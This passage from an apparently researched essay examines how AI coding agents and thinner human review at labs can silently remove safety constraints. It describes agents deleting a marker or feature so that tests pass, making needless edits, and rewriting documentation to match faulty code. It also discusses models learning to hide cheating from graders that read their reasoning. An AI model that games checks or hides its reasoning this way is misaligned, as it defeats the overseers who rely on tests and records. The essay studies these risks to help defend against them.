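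The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. Because there were more pull requests and people reviewed a smaller share of them, the number that no other person reviewed rose about ninefold.

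Results from public code are less uniform. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. That gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. The rate fell below 30% for "fleet operators", apparently people who direct many agents at once. It had been only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so agents explain only part of their low rate.

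*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, contributors with little ownership of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The pattern was reversed for changes written without AI. Newcomers using agents are the least likely to know why an old line of code exists, so their changes most need a second reader.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that after they started using agents, reviews took longer, reviewers commented more and a larger share of changes needed revision. The longer reviews are a bottleneck, but these findings also suggest that at least some reviewers are still reading the code.

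Anthropic has responded by sorting changes by risk. On the team that makes Claude Code, its programming agent, a classifier decides whether zero, one or two people must approve a change, and changes to some parts of the code always need human approval. This is close to the graded review that nuclear operators use. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* also recommends keeping human experts for security-sensitive code. But the Claude Code team aims to merge most changes with at most one human involved, who can be the author, so there would be no second person to ask why a line was being removed.

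The team has also claimed that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the Claude Code codebase, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). Hardly anyone understood the whole of a large system when people wrote the code either, but the person who wrote each part usually understood it and could answer questions about it.

### Why a low revert rate is weak evidence

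He and colleagues looked for signs that quality had suffered. The share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo a merged change, declined slightly as output doubled. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature during the next two weeks. Wang reports a similar pattern at Anthropic, where merged pull requests to Claude Code more than doubled from June to September while the share that engineers had to revert fell by more than 40%.

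This is decent evidence that AI-written code doesn't break things straight away, but it is weak evidence about silent drops, because engineers revert a change when they notice a problem and nobody notices a silent drop. Debian's edit to OpenSSL would have counted as a successful change for about 20 months, and the flag that switched off Anthropic's biological weapons filters for contractors would have counted as one for almost a year.

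The share of changes that engineers revert can also fall simply because agents add more harmless changes. If engineers revert ten of 1,000 changes, the share is 1%. If agents then add 2,000 harmless changes, the share falls to 0.33%, although the number of reverts is still ten. He and colleagues recognise this dilution, and they warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems.

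The Claude Code team uses revert and incident rates as the guardrail for reducing human review. That seems reasonable for a programming tool, where users complain when something stops working. For safety constraints, a lab would learn more by deliberately writing, say, 50 changes that each violate a known constraint, submitting them to the usual review on a test copy of the code, and counting how many get through. Anthropic did something similar with past bugs when it estimated that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of those behind earlier incidents on its claude.ai website. Catching those would be well worthwhile, but the estimate covers only bugs that people had already noticed.

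A missed violation matters more when the lab can't easily undo its effects. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built a product of about a million lines of code in five months without writing any of it by hand. Agents do almost all the reviewing, and few checks block a merge, because corrections take little effort and waiting slows the team down. Lopopolo admits this would be irresponsible for a team that produced code slowly. It would also be a bad policy for training code, however fast the team produced it, because fixing a grader doesn't fix a model already trained with it.

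### A file that every agent reads

Agents have a large advantage over people because they read what they are given. A *context file* contains standing instructions in a code repository that AI coding agents read before they work. Several tools share the AGENTS.md format, and Claude Code uses CLAUDE.md. A lab could write in its context file: "Never pass a model's reasoning to reward code. Models graded on their reasoning can learn to hide cheating. See ADR 12." An agent building the spreadsheet environment would then have the rule from the start.

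Few projects use context files this way. *Agent READMEs* (2025) sorted the instructions in such files into 16 categories. Testing, implementation details and architecture were the most common, and only 14.8% of files had anything about security. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* cites a census that found agent instructions in only 26.3% of 22,854 popular GitHub repositories. If the two samples are comparable, only about 4% of popular projects give agents any instruction about security. Some of the others may keep their security rules in tests or separate documents, which could be just as good.

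People seem to maintain these files. Between 59% and 67% of them, depending on the tool, had changed in more than one commit. However, the files mostly grow, because people rarely delete old instructions. The OpenAI team first put everything into one big AGENTS.md, which became "a graveyard of stale rules". Agents couldn't tell which rules still applied, and the file left less room for the task. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to other documents in the repository. Programs check that those documents are linked and up to date, and an agent regularly looks for documentation that no longer matches the code and proposes corrections.

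That last step could be dangerous for a safety constraint. When a diagram and the code disagree, the code is usually right and somebody should redraw the diagram. But ADR 12 requires that graders receive no reasoning, so if the spreadsheet environment sends it to them, the code is wrong. An agent that "corrects" the document to match the code removes the last evidence that the rule existed. A lab could let agents report such a mismatch but allow only the rule's owner to edit the record. It could protect the context file in the same way, since deleting one line from a file that every agent follows could affect thousands of later changes. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) lists work on security risks that enter through instruction files.

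The evidence on whether context files improve agents' work is mixed. McMillan's *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites an ETH Zurich study in which the files tended to reduce agents' success on Python tasks while raising the cost of running the model by more than 20%. In another study, agents with an AGENTS.md file finished faster and wrote less output. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* cites a finding that agents follow explicit instructions well but aren't helped by general overviews of a repository, which may help explain the mixed results. If that finding holds, a team could cut the overview and keep the rules. A safety rule could be worth keeping even if it made agents a little less successful on average, just as the infusion pump's limit is worth keeping even though it slows the pump.

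### Do agents keep the rules they are given?

AI agents mostly follow constraints on the code they write, at least on short tasks. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes an experiment with 247 runs, each checked against six constraints. The models broke a constraint in 47 of the 1,482 checks, or about 3%. An earlier count was 73, but 26 of those were scoring mistakes, which shows that programs that measure compliance can themselves be wrong.

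Models kept counter-intuitive constraints 9.3 percentage points less often than normal ones. Safety constraints can easily look counter-intuitive to someone who doesn't know the hazard. For example, an agent asked to improve a grader could reasonably treat the missing chain of thought as a bug.

Writing the constraints in a compact form instead of ordinary sentences made almost no difference to the results, and in a separate comparison Claude Opus did no better than a DeepSeek model. So a lab probably can't solve the problem by rewording its rules or switching to a stronger model, though both findings come from one experiment.

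Even a 3% failure rate can produce many violations when agents make many changes. If 900 changes a day touched a safety constraint and agents broke it in 3% of them, the lab's tests and reviewers would have to catch 27 violations a day.

Agents have more trouble with long pieces of work. McMillan found that the structure of a context file didn't affect how well agents followed it, but that they followed it less well as a session went on. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) makes agents repeatedly extend their own code as the specification changes. The specification covers only what the program must do, so the agent has to choose the internal structure and then build on it. In most runs, the structure got worse over time. Better prompts made the initial code cleaner but didn't stop the decline. This is indirect evidence, because the benchmark measures code quality and doesn't test safety rules, but the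 decline closely resembles architecture erosion over a much shorter time.

Agents can also do harm by being too helpful. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) asked three models of different sizes to repair violations of architectural rules, with and without findings from an external checker. The checker's findings let cheaper models repair violations, which supports backing a written rule with a test. But when agents working alone reviewed a change that contained no defect, they usually edited it anyway. Each needless edit risks removing a line that looks pointless. The experiment also measured how often agents removed a defect by deleting the feature that contained it. An agent at a lab might similarly make the marker test pass by deleting the marker, so the requirement for the owner's approval should apply to agents too.

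None of these experiments compared agents that had only the rule with agents that also had the reason for it. Such a test would be useful and inexpensive, and it could include a thousand agents within a week, which would not be possible with human programmers. Researchers could ask agents to fix a grader with strange scores, give the rule to all of them and the reason to only half, and count how many in each group let the reasoning through.

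Telling an agent the reason for a rule could help it follow the rule properly. Suppose an agent removes the reasoning section from a transcript, as the rule requires, but adds a summary of the reasoning to give the grader some context. This follows the rule's wording but defeats its purpose, and an agent that had been told about hidden cheating would be more likely to see the problem. However, an agent could also use the reason to justify an exception. It might conclude that a model repairing spreadsheets has no opportunity to cheat, so the rule needn't apply. A person could make the same mistake, but an agent is more likely to repeat it across forty environments in one afternoon.

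### Reasons written after the fact

An agent normally remembers nothing from one session to the next unless somebody, or the agent itself, has saved it in a file. Without that record, whatever the agent worked out about why a line of code was necessary is lost when the session ends. In effect, a team of agents has complete staff turnover every day. Lopopolo compares an unrecorded Slack discussion to one that took place before a new employee joined.

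The remedy takes little effort, because the agent can write down the reason before it finishes. The OpenAI team's agents do this for complex work, in plans that include a log of decisions and stay in the repository with the code. This removes the most common excuse in the survey by Tang and colleagues, which was a lack of time. But it doesn't help if nobody realises a decision was made. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement* (2026) describes earlier work by Konrad and colleagues, who found that coding agents make architectural decisions that nobody reviews as such. Changing only the wording of a request could produce a system with a different structure, and an engineer who doesn't know she made that choice won't ask for a record of the reason.

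Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, tested how well models can fill in the missing reasons for a decision later. They collected 100 architecture problems from Stack Overflow and GitHub, each with a decision and the arguments that human experts had given for it. Five models then generated their own arguments. The researchers tried asking directly, asking for step-by-step reasoning, and having five agents with different roles work together.

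The models came up with 63% to 72% of the experts' arguments, depending on the method. They also produced many others, so with every method only about 27% of their arguments matched one from the experts. Zhou and colleagues judged most of the extra arguments helpful, but they were unsure whether 4% to 5% were correct and considered 2% to 3% potentially misleading. The models included GPT-3.5 and an early version of GPT-4, which are now very old, and current ones would probably do better.

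These are good results for somebody choosing a design, since a helpful argument is helpful whoever thought of it. But when somebody is trying to preserve a safety constraint, the helpful arguments that nobody had made are the dangerous ones, because they look fine to everybody even though they had nothing to do with the decision. A misleading argument may at least look wrong to an expert.

Suppose a lab has an old, uncommented function that removes the reasoning from transcripts, and asks a model to document it. The model writes, "Removes reasoning to shorten transcripts and reduce grading costs." The function does have this benefit. A year later, grading has become very cheap, and an engineer looking for code to delete checks the recorded reason, finds that it no longer applies, and removes the function. She has done everything a careful engineer should do, but the constraint is gone. If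 the function had no comment, she might have asked somebody before removing it.

A more capable model would not necessarily prevent this. If an engineer left without recording the true reason or telling anyone, no model can recover it from the code, and a better model may just write a more convincing guess. If the reason was recorded in old commit messages or discussions, a model can search far more of them than a person would have patience for. So the model should be used to find reasons, and it should have to cite the message or document where it found each one.

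If the model can't find the reason, it can still help by saying so. A note saying "Reason unknown. May keep graders from seeing the model's reasoning. Ask the head of training infrastructure before removing" would take the model a few seconds to write and would have stopped the engineer.
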